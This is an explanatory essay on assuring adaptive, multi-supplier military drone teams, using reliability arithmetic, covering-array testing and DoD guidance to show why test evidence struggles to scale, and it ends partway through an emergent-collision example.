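# Assuring adaptive autonomous systems-of-systems in defence as they grow

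## The goal and the terms it is made of

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and an argument, that a system meets stated claims in a stated context. Engineers establish it for nuclear plants, railways and airliners before the public depends on them. Armed forces now want it for teams of autonomous machines that come from different suppliers, change their behaviour in use and act together. Such a team is a system-of-systems, a set of separately owned systems that are each useful alone and produce a joint capability by working together. While engineers gather evidence about the team, machines join or crash and suppliers send new software, and each change can remove some of the grounds for earlier confidence.

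Take a search team of $N$ small drones. Six suppliers have each delivered one type, and each type runs one of three software versions. Each type also flies alone on other jobs, and its supplier issues new software on its own schedule. The army that sends the team out makes three claims for it. The drones keep at least 5 metres apart. They stay inside the assigned area. They search 90 per cent of that area in 30 minutes, even after losing up to a fifth of their number. Let $p_i(t)$ stand for the position of drone $i$ at time $t$, $A$ for the area, $S(t)$ for the part of it that the team has searched by time $t$, and $L$ for the number of drones lost. The claims then read:

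$$\lVert p_i(t)-p_j(t)\rVert \ge 5\ \text{m} \quad \text{for every pair of drones in flight}$$

$$p_i(t) \in A \quad \text{for every drone in flight}$$

$$\frac{\text{area}(S(30\ \text{min}))}{\text{area}(A)} \ge 0.9 \quad \text{whenever } L \le N/5$$

Whether a drone stays inside the area depends only on that drone. Separation depends on two drones, which may come from different suppliers. The search claim is about the whole team, and no supplier can establish it from its own product.

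### Assurance and the work that feeds it

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified system does what its users need in its real setting. In the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a plan for US military research on testing autonomy, a working group described these as asking whether you built the system correctly and whether it is the right solution to the problem. Suppose the specification requires a drone to turn away whenever another drone comes within 8 metres. An engineer who works through the code and proves that it always gives the command to turn has verified that requirement without flying anything. If soldiers then find that the drones fly too high to spot a person under trees, the system has failed validation even though it passed verification.

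Test and evaluation means running a system, or a simulation of it, and judging the results. For example, a range crew might fly thirty drones, switch off six and measure how much ground the others search. The crew can use the flight for verification, by comparing the result with the specification, or for validation, by comparing it with what the soldiers need. The flight shows only what happened under that day's conditions, and any broader conclusion needs a supporting argument. Developmental testing informs the builders while they can still change the design, and operational testing assesses whether ordinary units can use the system in combat conditions.

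Test results alone do not amount to acceptance of risk or authority to operate, as the Department of Defense working group noted. They go as a body of evidence to a certification board, and then to the official who decides on the programme. The assurance case links the evidence to that decision through a structured argument that connects claims about a system to the evidence for them. For the drone team, it would have to explain, among other things, why tests of thirty drones on a range are evidence of how forty would behave over a town.

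Trust is a separate concept, which the working group treated as a state in people's minds that can be too high or too low. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called on designers to make a system trustworthy for its missions and to let people or other machines determine, during use, whether it is still working within its competence. The second requirement matters more for a team that changes, because evidence gathered during design describes the team as it was then.

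### What makes a system-of-systems

The word "system" is too broad to be useful by itself, since even a personal computer consists of parts that are systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, therefore proposed two tests for a system-of-systems. Operational independence means that the components could still do useful work for their own customers if the whole were taken apart. Managerial independence means that the components do in fact operate on their own, and that separate organisations acquire them and keep them going for purposes besides those of the whole. An air defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres passes if no single authority buys or commands it all. A single missile fails, however intricate, because its motor, body and sensor cannot do useful work on their own. In Maier's in-between case, a single body buys and runs the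 air defence network and removes whatever would let its elements work alone. The network then stops being a system-of-systems, although its hardware looks much the same.

Size and distance do not determine whether something is a system-of-systems under Maier's two tests of independence. A warship can hold an integrated air defence within one hull, and the American telephone system covered a continent under central control. *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) uses a narrower definition that requires five characteristics: the two kinds of independence, geographical distribution, evolutionary development and emergent behaviour. Its example is a group of drones that belong to several city councils. Each drone has its own missions, but the drones sometimes fly together to watch a flood zone, splitting into smaller flocks and rejoining. For assurance, Maier's tests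 matter more than distance because they determine who may change a component without asking anyone else.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that arises from interactions and appears in no single component's design. Cavalcante and colleagues also define it as unexpected, which they admit makes designing for it an oxymoron. The weaker definition is more useful to an engineer. It covers intended behaviour, such as drones spreading evenly over the search area because each avoids its neighbours. It also covers behaviour that makes a claim false, as when drones of two types keep dodging each other until both cross the boundary.

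A system-of-systems differs from one large system in how much control anyone has over its parts. A bomber may be far more complex than the drone team, but its chief engineer can order a change to any part and have the tests run again. A swarm of identical drones from a single supplier also falls short of a system-of-systems, even if it numbers hundreds and its behaviour is emergent. Because the drones are copies, they share any software fault, and one release changes them all. The mixed team's organiser cannot make changes in either way and can mostly set only the interface. Maier accordingly held that the architecture of a system-of-systems is in most cases its communication standards. He warned that developers who overestimate their control over how the whole evolves may fail to design for cooperation that they cannot command.

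Systems-of-systems vary in how much control anyone has over them, and Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) sort them into four types by who sets the objectives, holds the money and has the authority.

| Type | Who controls what | Defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | One management has objectives, funding and authority for the whole; the components are subordinate to it | Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme for networked vehicles, sensors and drones |
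| Acknowledged | The whole has its own objectives, management and funding; so does each component | The US Air Force's Air Operations Center, from which commanders plan and run air campaigns |
| Collaborative | Nobody manages the whole; owners cooperate voluntarily on a shared interest | Communities of interest, whose members agree on how to exchange data |
| Virtual | As in the collaborative type, but the components' owners do not know about each other | The Global Information Grid, the Pentagon's worldwide information networks |

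The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Dahmann and Baldwin call directed systems-of-systems relatively rare and often not purely directed, and they report that the US ballistic missile defence system is among the most frequently cited examples. Other accounts from the same years classify it as acknowledged. The difference matters in practice because directed systems-of-systems are the most like ordinary systems and the best suited to ordinary engineering. The drone team is acknowledged, since a commander sets its task and answers for the result while six suppliers continue to manage their own products.

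The Department of Defense's official definition of a system of systems is looser than Maier's. Its 2008 *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* requires only that independent and useful systems combine into a larger one with unique capabilities. George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* predicts that systems of systems will dominate nearly all future mission areas, in peace and in war.

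### Automation, autonomy and four ways of adapting

The working group behind the 2015 Department of Defense strategy distinguished automation from autonomy by how a system handles unexpected situations. An automated system works with little or no human involvement but does only the specific tasks its designers gave it, usually by following simple rules. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. For example, a drone that flies home when its battery drops below a set level is automated, while one that finds a way around a crane missing from its map has some autonomy.

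Ten years later, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defined autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine that can carry it out without external control. This definition no longer refers to unanticipated situations, so a drone that follows an elaborate but fixed set of rules could count as merely automated in 2015 and as autonomous in 2025. The later wording suits testers better, because they can more easily establish that a task has been delegated to a machine than show that nobody anticipated a situation.

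An adaptive system is one whose response to the same input can change. Random variation alone does not count as adaptation. For example, sensor noise may vary a drone's response from one flight to the next even though nothing in the drone has adapted. The search team can adapt in four ways.

- **Replanning.** The drones meet a strong headwind and deal out the remaining search strips afresh. The same empty field ahead now brings a turn where it would have brought straight flight.
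- **Regrouping after losses.** The survivors divide the ground of the missing drones, and one of them may stop searching to relay radio messages. Kearns (2018), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a briefing on the Pentagon's autonomy research, listed this ability to reorganise among the goals for teams of both like and unlike machines.
- **Learning in the field.** A machine alters its own decision rules from experience. The Department of Defense guidebook has the example of a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces, a change that testers might barely notice and that could spoil its performance on brown ground generally. Such learning is not yet widespread in the field.
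- **Updates between missions.** A supplier replaces the software, perhaps every week or even every day.

These changes affect earlier test evidence differently. After replanning or regrouping, a drone still runs the program that the testers examined, though it may be in a situation they never tried. After learning or an update, the earlier results describe a previous version of the program. An update comes with a version number, but two drones of one type that learn separately can come to differ without any such label, and the army would then have as many versions to account for as it has drones.

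### The strategy of 2015

In 2010 the US Air Force published *Technology Horizons*, a report on the science it would need up to 2030. Its author, W. J. A. Dahm, argued that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that only the less autonomous ones could be certified because suitable methods of verification and validation were lacking. This was an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. According to a 2012 Defense Science Board report, the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed the formal test process because it was needed immediately in the wars of the day. The lack of methods had evidently not kept those systems out of use, but they had minimal autonomy, and Dahm's argument was about more autonomous systems.

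The Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven research priorities in April 2011. The Pentagon then formed what became the Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinates autonomy research across the armed services. Its working group on testing published the Department of Defense strategy in May 2015 and named four challenges. The first was state-space explosion, in which the conditions and decisions to examine multiply until nobody can search them all. The others were unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour, and communication between people and machines.

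The document is inconsistent on the first of these. The group described testing all possible states and inputs as standard practice that is now out of reach. Some pages later, it said the belief that anyone exhaustively tests present software is misguided, and that confidence in such software comes from a series of quality steps and checklists. The later passage is more believable, and it usefully lowers the standard for new methods. They have to justify as much confidence as those steps do, but they don't have to replace exhaustive testing, which never happened.

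The working group also found six gaps in engineering practice. Programmes lacked verifiable requirements, and they lacked common standards for models, designs and interfaces. Test ranges and testers were not equipped for systems that learn or adapt. Certification often assumed that a human operator would compensate for brittle software, which copes badly with errors and new situations. That assumption weakens as operators become less involved. There was no accepted way to check behaviour during operation. Safety arguments were mostly manual and subjective, and often could not be reused.

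The drone team's search claim is an example of how easy it is to overlook an unverifiable requirement. With $N = 30$, the team may lose six drones. If they are lost at the start, each of the other 24 must cover a quarter more ground. But if they are lost in the twenty-ninth minute before sending their findings, the survivors have one minute to search the lost drones' ground again. The claim doesn't specify which of these losses the team must withstand, so no test can pass or fail it until someone decides.

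Under the same gap the Department of Defense working group called for measures of how well agents collaborate, and added in brackets "e.g., 10+ agents". The figure is modest beside the swarms that planners discuss. It also stands in a list of things that still needed measures, so it records neither a target nor an achievement. The group then set five goals:

1. requirements in mathematical form, which engineers can analyse and trace through the design;
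2. evidence from every level of design, to lighten the load on final tests;
3. cumulative evidence, with results recorded and reused from early research through operational testing;
4. prediction and recovery during operation, so that a simpler mechanism keeps a complex system within allowed behaviour;
5. assurance arguments made from reusable pieces of evidence.

The plan uses compositional verification throughout, especially in its second goal. This means verifying parts separately and using the results to draw a conclusion about the whole. The group hoped this would reduce the verification left to do at system level. However, the plan refers to the subcomponents of an autonomous agent, and a single builder can usually inspect all of those. Before the same can be done for drones from six suppliers, someone must get the suppliers to disclose what their products assume about each other.

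By 2018 the scope had widened. Kearns repeated the five goals and described the field as running from algorithms to "scalable teams of multiple agents". Funding had not grown as much. The briefing put spending on autonomy research at about $520 million for the 2018 fiscal year. It described dedicated work on testing and verification as an area of low investment, though programmes under other headings funded some of this work.

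### The guidebook of 2025

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook, nearly 200 pages long, comes from the Pentagon's office for developmental testing. Its advice is mainly for government test teams and is not binding. Binding rules for autonomous weapons are in other documents, notably the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The guidebook covers military systems that act physically and independently on land, in water, in the air or in space, and that work with other systems and with people. These systems may use machine learning or complex hand-written rules. The guidebook covers neither decision aids that take no physical action nor automatic devices without complex rules.

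The office lists two overarching challenges, thirteen specific ones and 29 methods, with a matrix that marks which methods may help with which challenges. A mark is a recommendation and does not show how well the method has worked, or on how many machines. One overarching challenge is to replace separate stages of testing with continuous testing, from the first experiments to systems already in service. Testers then have to deliver results fast enough to influence the next update without making those results less credible. The other challenge concerns the loop in which a machine observes, orients itself, decides and acts, because a delay or error in one step can grow in later steps.

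The 2015 strategy appears among the guidebook's references, and most of its concerns have a counterpart in the later list.

| Challenge or gap in 2015 | Nearest heading among the challenges of 2025 |
|---|---|
| State-space explosion | Test adequacy and coverage |
| Unpredictable environments | Test adequacy and coverage; mission evolution |
| Emergent behaviour | No heading of its own; in part, integration and interoperability |
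| Human-machine communication | Human-autonomy teaming |
| Verifiable requirements | Requirements |
| Standards for models, designs and interfaces | In part, integration and interoperability |
| Test ranges, test beds and skills | Infrastructure; personnel |
| Reliance on operators to compensate for brittleness | Human-autonomy teaming; safety |
| Checks during operation | No heading; run-time assurance appears among the methods |
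| Reuse of evidence | Testing as a continuum |
| No heading | Exploitable vulnerabilities; ethics; data; black-box components; dynamic learning |

The additions largely reflect the rise of machine learning. Learned components depend on data and are often "black boxes", meaning that testers cannot trace how they turn inputs into outputs. In 2015, learning in the field was one of several reasons for the explosion of states. It now has its own heading, "dynamic learning", with the warning that any test result is only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing.

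For mixed teams, the change in how interaction is treated is more telling. Emergent behaviour was one of four main challenges in 2015, but in the Department of Defense guidebook it appears as a feature of autonomous systems and a glossary entry. It has been partly replaced by integration and interoperability, where the office asks testers to examine teaming between systems that different organisations developed independently, a description that closely fits the six-supplier drone team. This focus is narrower, because drones can exchange every message correctly and still crowd each other out of the search area. Worked examples might show testers how to look for such effects, but the 2025 edition leaves its case studies, including those on swarms, to a later expansion.

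## Why testing cannot keep up as components are added

Assurance scales if the effort needed to support a claim of fixed strength grows slowly as the team gains components and component types and undergoes more changes. For example, the claim might be, at 95 per cent confidence, that the drones keep 5 metres apart in all but one mission in a thousand. Let $E(N,k,c)$ be the effort, in flights or working hours, needed to support this claim for $N$ drones of $k$ types after $c$ changes. A reasonable standard for slow growth is that doubling any one of $N$, $k$ and $c$ should no more than double $E$. The claim's strength has to stay fixed because any method appears to scale if the army accepts weaker claims as the team grows.

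A method can scale with one kind of growth but not another. For example, a proof that holds for any number of identical drones takes no more work for a hundred than for ten, but engineers may have to redo it after every software release.

### How fast the cases multiply

The separation claim is about pairs of drones, and a team of $N$ drones has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. The number of joint states grows much faster. If each drone is always in one of ten modes, such as climbing, searching, dodging, relaying messages or flying home, the team has $10^N$ joint states. The search claim also depends on which drones are missing, since losing six from one corner leaves the remaining drones with different work than losing six scattered ones.

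| Drones | Pairs | Joint states | Ways to lose up to a fifth of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | $10^5$ | 6 |
| 20 | 190 | $10^{20}$ | 6,196 |
| 100 | 4,950 | $10^{100}$ | about $7\times10^{20}$ |

A computer that checked a billion joint states a second would need about 3,000 years for twenty drones.

Each added type of drone multiplies the number of possible combinations of software versions, however many drones there are. If all drones of a type run the same version, six types with three versions each give $3^6 = 729$ combinations, and a seventh type would raise this to 2,187. If a release can reach only some drones of a type, each type may be running any one, any two or all three of its versions. That makes seven possibilities per type, and the count for six types rises to $7^6$, or 117,649.

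A system's surroundings also add to the conditions that testers must consider. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook lists ten weather factors, from temperature to sun angle, along with terrain, clutter, enemy actions and teammates. The department estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations. That is plausible, since twenty factors with three settings each already give 3.5 billion. The department acknowledges that every system poses this problem but considers it far harder for autonomous ones. Human operators used to observe the conditions and adjust the machine, but testers must now evaluate how well the machine does this itself.

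Past events further increase the number of cases to test. The Department of Defense working group noted in 2015 that an autonomous decision can depend on earlier situations as well as the present one. Two teams in the same joint state may therefore act differently because one has just lost a drone.

These counts do not prove that testing fails, because most of the $10^{20}$ states may lead to the same harmless behaviour and testers have always worked from samples.

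### What a run of clean missions can establish

Suppose the team fails a mission with unknown probability $p$, and that missions are independent of each other. The chance of $n$ missions in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see such a run can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of $p$ that would have made it less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out solves

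$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is very nearly 3. For a bound of one in a thousand, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.999$, which means 2,995 clean missions. At 30 minutes each, one team would have to fly around the clock for 62 days. A test plan that tolerates a single failure needs about 4,700 missions for the same bound.

This formula does not depend on the number of drones. If testers treat the whole team as one object and never alter it, 2,995 missions are enough for five drones or for a hundred, although each mission with a hundred costs more. But if the team changes and every combination of versions needs its own evidence, the army needs $729 \times 2{,}995$ clean missions, about 2.2 million, which would take one team 125 years.

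Testers could run fewer missions by drawing a version combination at random for each one, in the proportions that units will use. Then 2,995 missions without a failure would bound the average failure probability over all 729 combinations. But if all combinations are equally common, one of them could fail in 73 per cent of its missions while the average stayed at one in a thousand. The average may satisfy a planner who answers for the whole fleet over a year, but it is little help to a commander about to launch one particular combination.

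Updates also limit the time available for testing. If each of six suppliers issues a release every week, evenly spaced, the team changes every 28 hours. One team can fly 56 missions in that time, and even if all 56 succeed, the failure probability could still be 5 per cent. To fly 2,995 missions in 28 hours, the army would need 54 teams flying day and night, or 1,620 drones at thirty per team.

Testing takes too long to confirm very strict reliability claims, even when the system doesn't change. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. Their model treats each input as a trial with a constant failure probability, and at that limit it implies a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. A test of one copy would take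 more than a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar limit by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who begins with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for a time $t_0$ without failing should put the probability that it lasts a further time $t$ at

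$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives one half, so after 1,500 hours of flying without a failure, the team has an even chance of completing another 1,500 without one. Drawing a stronger conclusion requires strong confidence in the system before testing. In the paper's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours beforehand.

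Testing can show that a fixed drone team meets a modest target, such as one failure in a thousand missions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because technical sophistication also protects against the enemy. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, though not tightly enough for critical avionics. Testing a drone team becomes difficult because the team changes and because even a modest target for the whole team requires a much stricter one for each component.

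### The error budget

If each of $N$ components fails with probability $p$, and one failure is enough to make the claim false, the probability that the claim fails is at most $Np$. It equals $Np$ if no two components fail together. By this reasoning, to keep the probability that the claim fails below one in a thousand, the army must keep each drone's failure probability below $0.001/N$. For five drones, that limit is one in 5,000, which takes about 15,000 flights without a failure to support. For a hundred drones, it is one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000.

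How serious this problem is depends on the claim being tested. Whether a drone stays inside the area depends on that drone alone, unless another drone makes it dodge. Drones of the same type and version can share evidence, so a hundred-drone team of six types needs $6 \times 300{,}000$, or 1.8 million, solo flights. The total doubles when the number of drones doubles, which barely meets the yardstick for scaling, and after an update only one supplier has to repeat its share of the flights.

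The total failure rate allowed under the separation claim must be divided among all the pairs of components. With 4,950 pairs, each may fail in only about one mission in five million, and showing this for one pair takes about 15 million trials without a failure. Pairs of the same two types can pool their results, but six types still make 21 kinds of pair, counting each type paired with itself. A single release from one supplier that changes one type affects six of those 21 kinds.

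The team can lose a fifth of its drones and still complete the search. This seems to exempt the search claim from the budget, but only if the drones fail independently. In a team of thirty, seven losses would exceed the allowance. If each drone drops out of one mission in a hundred, independently of the others, seven or more are lost in fewer than two missions in 100 million. But if each supplier provides five drones, a fault shared by two suppliers' drones removes ten at once.

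Butler and Finelli examined this kind of assumption in software, where engineers had hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs, and coincident failures were far more common than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody. For instance, low sun over wet roofs might confuse cameras from several suppliers. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment can establish independence at very low failure rates, because the coincidences that would refute it are too rare to observe.

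Modelling dependence explicitly also has a limit. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that reliability analysis stays tractable only if each model contains few interacting components and their interactions are simple to describe.

### The case against relying on testing

The arithmetic belongs to a wider argument, which has four premises:

1. Nobody can test every case.
2. A sample supports a conclusion about use only if it represents use.
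3. Adaptation changes the team after testers have sampled it.
4. An adversary chooses some of the conditions.

If all four hold, test results alone cannot justify a claim of fixed strength about a team that grows and changes. Each is true to some degree but faces a serious objection.

### Covering combinations instead of cases

Nobody can test every case in ordinary software either, yet people rely on it every day. Being unable to test every case therefore proves little unless the untested cases are likely to contain failures that the tested ones would not reveal. Combinatorial testing gives a reason to think that such failures are often unlikely.

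Pairwise testing is based on the observation that most software failures are triggered by a single setting or a combination of two. Testers therefore make sure that every pair of settings occurs in at least one test, and leave most full combinations untested. A list of tests with this property is called a covering array. The array below is for four drone types with three versions each. Any two type columns contain all nine pairs of versions, so nine flights cover every pair, whereas testing every full combination would take 81.

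| Flight | Type A | Type B | Type C | Type D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Covering every pair takes few extra flights as types are added. For all six types, the shortest list that covers every pair has 12 flights, against 729 possible combinations. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives the optimal sizes for factors with three values each: 11 tests for five factors, 12 for seven, 13 for nine and 14 for ten. From five factors to ten, the number of possible combinations rises from 243 to 59,049.

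There is decent evidence that most software failures depend on only a few parameters. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that a single value caused roughly 40 per cent of the failures in a web server, and pairs of values another 30 per cent. Values of three or fewer parameters accounted for almost 90 per cent. They called such results "not conclusive". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says on its web page *Combinatorial testing* that no failure involving more than six factors has turned up since. It also reports several studies in which covering four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

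But the saving shrinks quickly as testers look for failures that involve more settings. Colbourn, a mathematician who has surveyed covering arrays, notes that covering all $t$-way combinations of $v$ values takes at least $v^t$ tests. With three versions per type, that is at least 27 tests for triples, 81 for four-way combinations and 243 for five-way ones. With only six types, six-way coverage, which NIST regards as effectively exhaustive, requires testing all 729 configurations. The 12 flights that cover every pair can include at most 240 of the 540 possible triples.

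A covering array also reliably finds only failures that occur every time the combination is flown. If two versions crowd each other in one mission in a thousand, a single flight with that pair will almost certainly not reveal the problem. The army could fly 2,995 missions for each of the 12 combinations, or about 36,000 in total, which would take one team two years instead of 125. But the result extends to the other 717 combinations only if no failure requires three particular versions together, and the studies of web servers and similar software cannot establish that for drones.

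Choosing the factors also takes judgement. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about pictures, notes that what coverage guarantees depends on how testers divide inputs into factors. It cites research in which covering more of a neural network's internal activity did not reliably uncover more defects. Drone teams are also difficult to test because testers can install a software version but cannot simply put a drone into a chosen mode. A drone starts to dodge when its own program triggers the manoeuvre, so thirty drones may never produce the combination that the test plan requires.

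Practical constraints complicate even the choice of versions to test. If two releases use incompatible radio formats, the plan must leave out that pair and still cover the rest. *SeqTG* (2026) describes finding the smallest test set under complex industrial constraints as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. This is inconvenient but does not prevent testing, because a plan slightly longer than the shortest one works equally well.

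Grouping similar cases could reduce the number of tests even more. If twenty drones are identical and only the number in each mode matters, the $10^{20}$ joint states reduce to about 10 million. Testers can likewise treat a wind of 4 metres per second much like one of 5 if an aerodynamic model shows that little changes in between. Littlewood and Strigini object that software lacks this continuity. A drone programmed to turn at 8 metres behaves differently at 7.99 and 8.01, and failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. The Department of Defense guidebook raises the same problem for learned components, which may have no underlying physical model that predicts their outputs. Grouping is sound where somebody can show why the members of a group behave alike, which takes analysis that test results cannot replace.

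### Whether the sample represents use

A bound of $3/n$ applies only to missions like those in the sample. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program has no reliability apart from the environment in which it runs, and that nobody could convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Three thousand missions over a desert range therefore provide little evidence of how reliable a system would be in a town. The Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes the number of test points from the realism of each, and warns that tests in ideal conditions lead people to overestimate a system.

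One remedy, proposed in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), is to license a machine only for the conditions in which evidence supports it. In the paper's example, a reconnaissance drone is first licensed for light winds over flat ground, later for stronger winds or obstructed ground but not both together, and only at the end for general use. This approach is sensible, but it makes the team unavailable in the conditions that are hardest to test.

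Good experimental design helps too. Department of Defense regulations require scientific test and analysis techniques, which include designed experiments, statistical analysis, and sequential testing, in which earlier results determine the next tests. These methods work best when each mission yields a measurement. If the share of ground searched varies between missions with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, thirty missions are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.7 of a point. Testers learn much less about separation from each flight if they record only whether the claim held, and earlier results may show no sign of a rare collision.

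The strongest practical objection is that mass-produced drones can accumulate flights quickly. A supplier whose 1,000 drones each fly ten times a day completes 300,000 flights in a month, enough for the area claim in a hundred-drone team. Other products have built convincing reliability records by running in large numbers. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, complex software products that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

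This objection largely succeeds for claims about one drone, but it is much weaker for claims about a team, because the same 1,000 drones form only 33 teams of thirty. Drones that cross one field on the same afternoon also share the wind, the light and the software, so their flights are not independent trials. The drones also have to fly before the evidence about them exists. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours. Gathering enough real-world data would mean putting unverified vehicles into service for a long time. Simulation can supply more trials without that risk, if it is faithful enough.

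### Whether earlier results survive a change

Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure probability, and noted that testing is harder if the probability changes, because testers would then have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest in a mission. An adaptive team may also change between missions. Tate and colleagues concluded that for such systems, particularly those that learn, the test phase may in practice never end.

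Learning in the field is the most troublesome kind of change because it can undo good behaviour without any visible event. The Department of Defense guidebook describes drift, in which performance gradually moves away from what the mission needs, and "catastrophic forgetting", in which new lessons eventually replace nearly all the original training. The risk is greatest when everyday work does not include rare but important situations. A drone that searches open fields for months may lose the skill it needs among buildings, and the loss would not show in its daily record.

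Switching learning off removes one source of change, but the machine then cannot adjust to an enemy's new tactics. Freezing the software is harder in the six-supplier team, because the army does not control the release schedules and some updates will close security holes. Even with both measures, the team must still replan, because the search claim depends on it.

Updates that mostly repair faults should make a team of autonomous systems more reliable than earlier tests indicated, but further gains take increasingly long testing because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini applied a reliability growth model, which predicts the next failure from the times between earlier ones, to test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054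 units of running time, while total test time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364.

Repairs can also introduce faults, and there is no limit to how much damage a bad one can do. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody can say how much of the evidence for an old release still applies to a new one. They cite data on large systems whose reliability eventually levelled off, when a further fix was as likely to do harm as good. They also give a formula for the probability that a development method will succeed again after succeeding $n$ times out of $n$, which is $(n+1)/(n+2)$ if nothing else is known about the method. A supplier with twenty good releases therefore has a 95 per cent chance that its next one will be good. If six such suppliers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all six of their next releases will be good is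 only 76 per cent.

So the figure of 2.2 million missions is a worst case, which assumes that evidence from testing one combination of versions never applies to another. Some evidence surely carries over when a supplier changes ten lines of code out of a million, but the army cannot justify running fewer missions until someone has analysed what those ten lines affect.

### Conditions that an enemy picks

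Random sampling protects against conditions that occur by chance. Suppose a pattern of radio interference makes the drones collide and occurs naturally in one mission in 10,000. Testers who fly 2,995 random missions have about a one in four chance of encountering it. If they miss it, their upper bound of one in a thousand on the average failure rate is still correct, because the pattern adds only one in 10,000 to that rate. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can transmit it on every mission, and the average from random missions then no longer predicts how often the drones will collide.

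An enemy that does not know the team's weakness in advance can still discover it by watching missions. The Department of Defense group observed in 2015 that an autonomous system's surroundings include actors who respond to what it does, and that their responses lead to new situations.

Testers can also act as adversaries, by hiring people to attack the drones or having a computer search for the conditions that bring the drones closest together. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends automated outlier search and boundary testing among its remedies for poor coverage. Such searches can find in days a failure that random flights would take years to reveal, and a supplier can then repair it. But a search that finds nothing does not justify a bound of $3/n$, because its trials are not sampled at random from actual use. It shows only that these attackers failed with the time and tools they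 had. To rule out a collision under interference nobody has thought of, the army would need an argument that covers all interference, or a mechanism that keeps the drones apart whatever signals they receive.

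## Why evidence about the parts does not add up

Having each supplier test its own drone costs less than flying the whole team. Six good reports can then be combined to support the area claim, because that claim concerns each drone separately. For separation and search, combining the reports can lead to a false conclusion about the team even if every report is true.

Let $G_i$ be the statement that drone $i$ meets its own specification, and let $C$ be a claim about the team. The reports add up if

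$$G_1 \text{ and } G_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } G_N \;\Rightarrow\; C,$$

where the arrow means that $C$ must hold whenever everything on the left does. Harmful emergent behaviour is a counterexample to this, a mission in which every drone meets its specification and $C$ is false all the same.

| What went wrong | Do the drones meet their specifications? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent behaviour | All of them do | Two drones both climb to avoid each other, and collide |
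| Component failure | One does not | A motor stops and the drone falls |
| Common-cause failure | Several do not, for one reason | Three suppliers bought the same faulty map software |

The table omits surprise because surprise depends on what people expect. Cavalcante and colleagues argue that an observer who knew how each drone behaves still could not deduce that the drones will flock. That may be true of someone who studies drones one at a time, but a computer can simulate them together. In 1987, Craig Reynolds produced realistic flocks by simulating birds that each followed three rules about their neighbours. Flocking is still emergent, even though it has surprised few engineers since then.

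The definition's weakness is that it depends on what the specifications say. If a supplier promised that its drone would never come within 5 metres of another, whatever the other did, every collision would count as a component failure. No sensible supplier would promise that, because a faster drone can always fly into a slower one. So suppliers promise less, which leaves room for emergent failures, where the army's claim proves false even though every supplier has kept its promises. No product is defective when this happens, and no supplier is obviously obliged to fix the problem.

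### How sound drones make an unsound team

In the two-drone example, each supplier programmed its drone to climb when another comes within 8 metres, and tested this against a drone that held its course. Both drones passed. When the two types meet head-on, they both climb and keep closing, because each supplier assumed that the other drone would not react.

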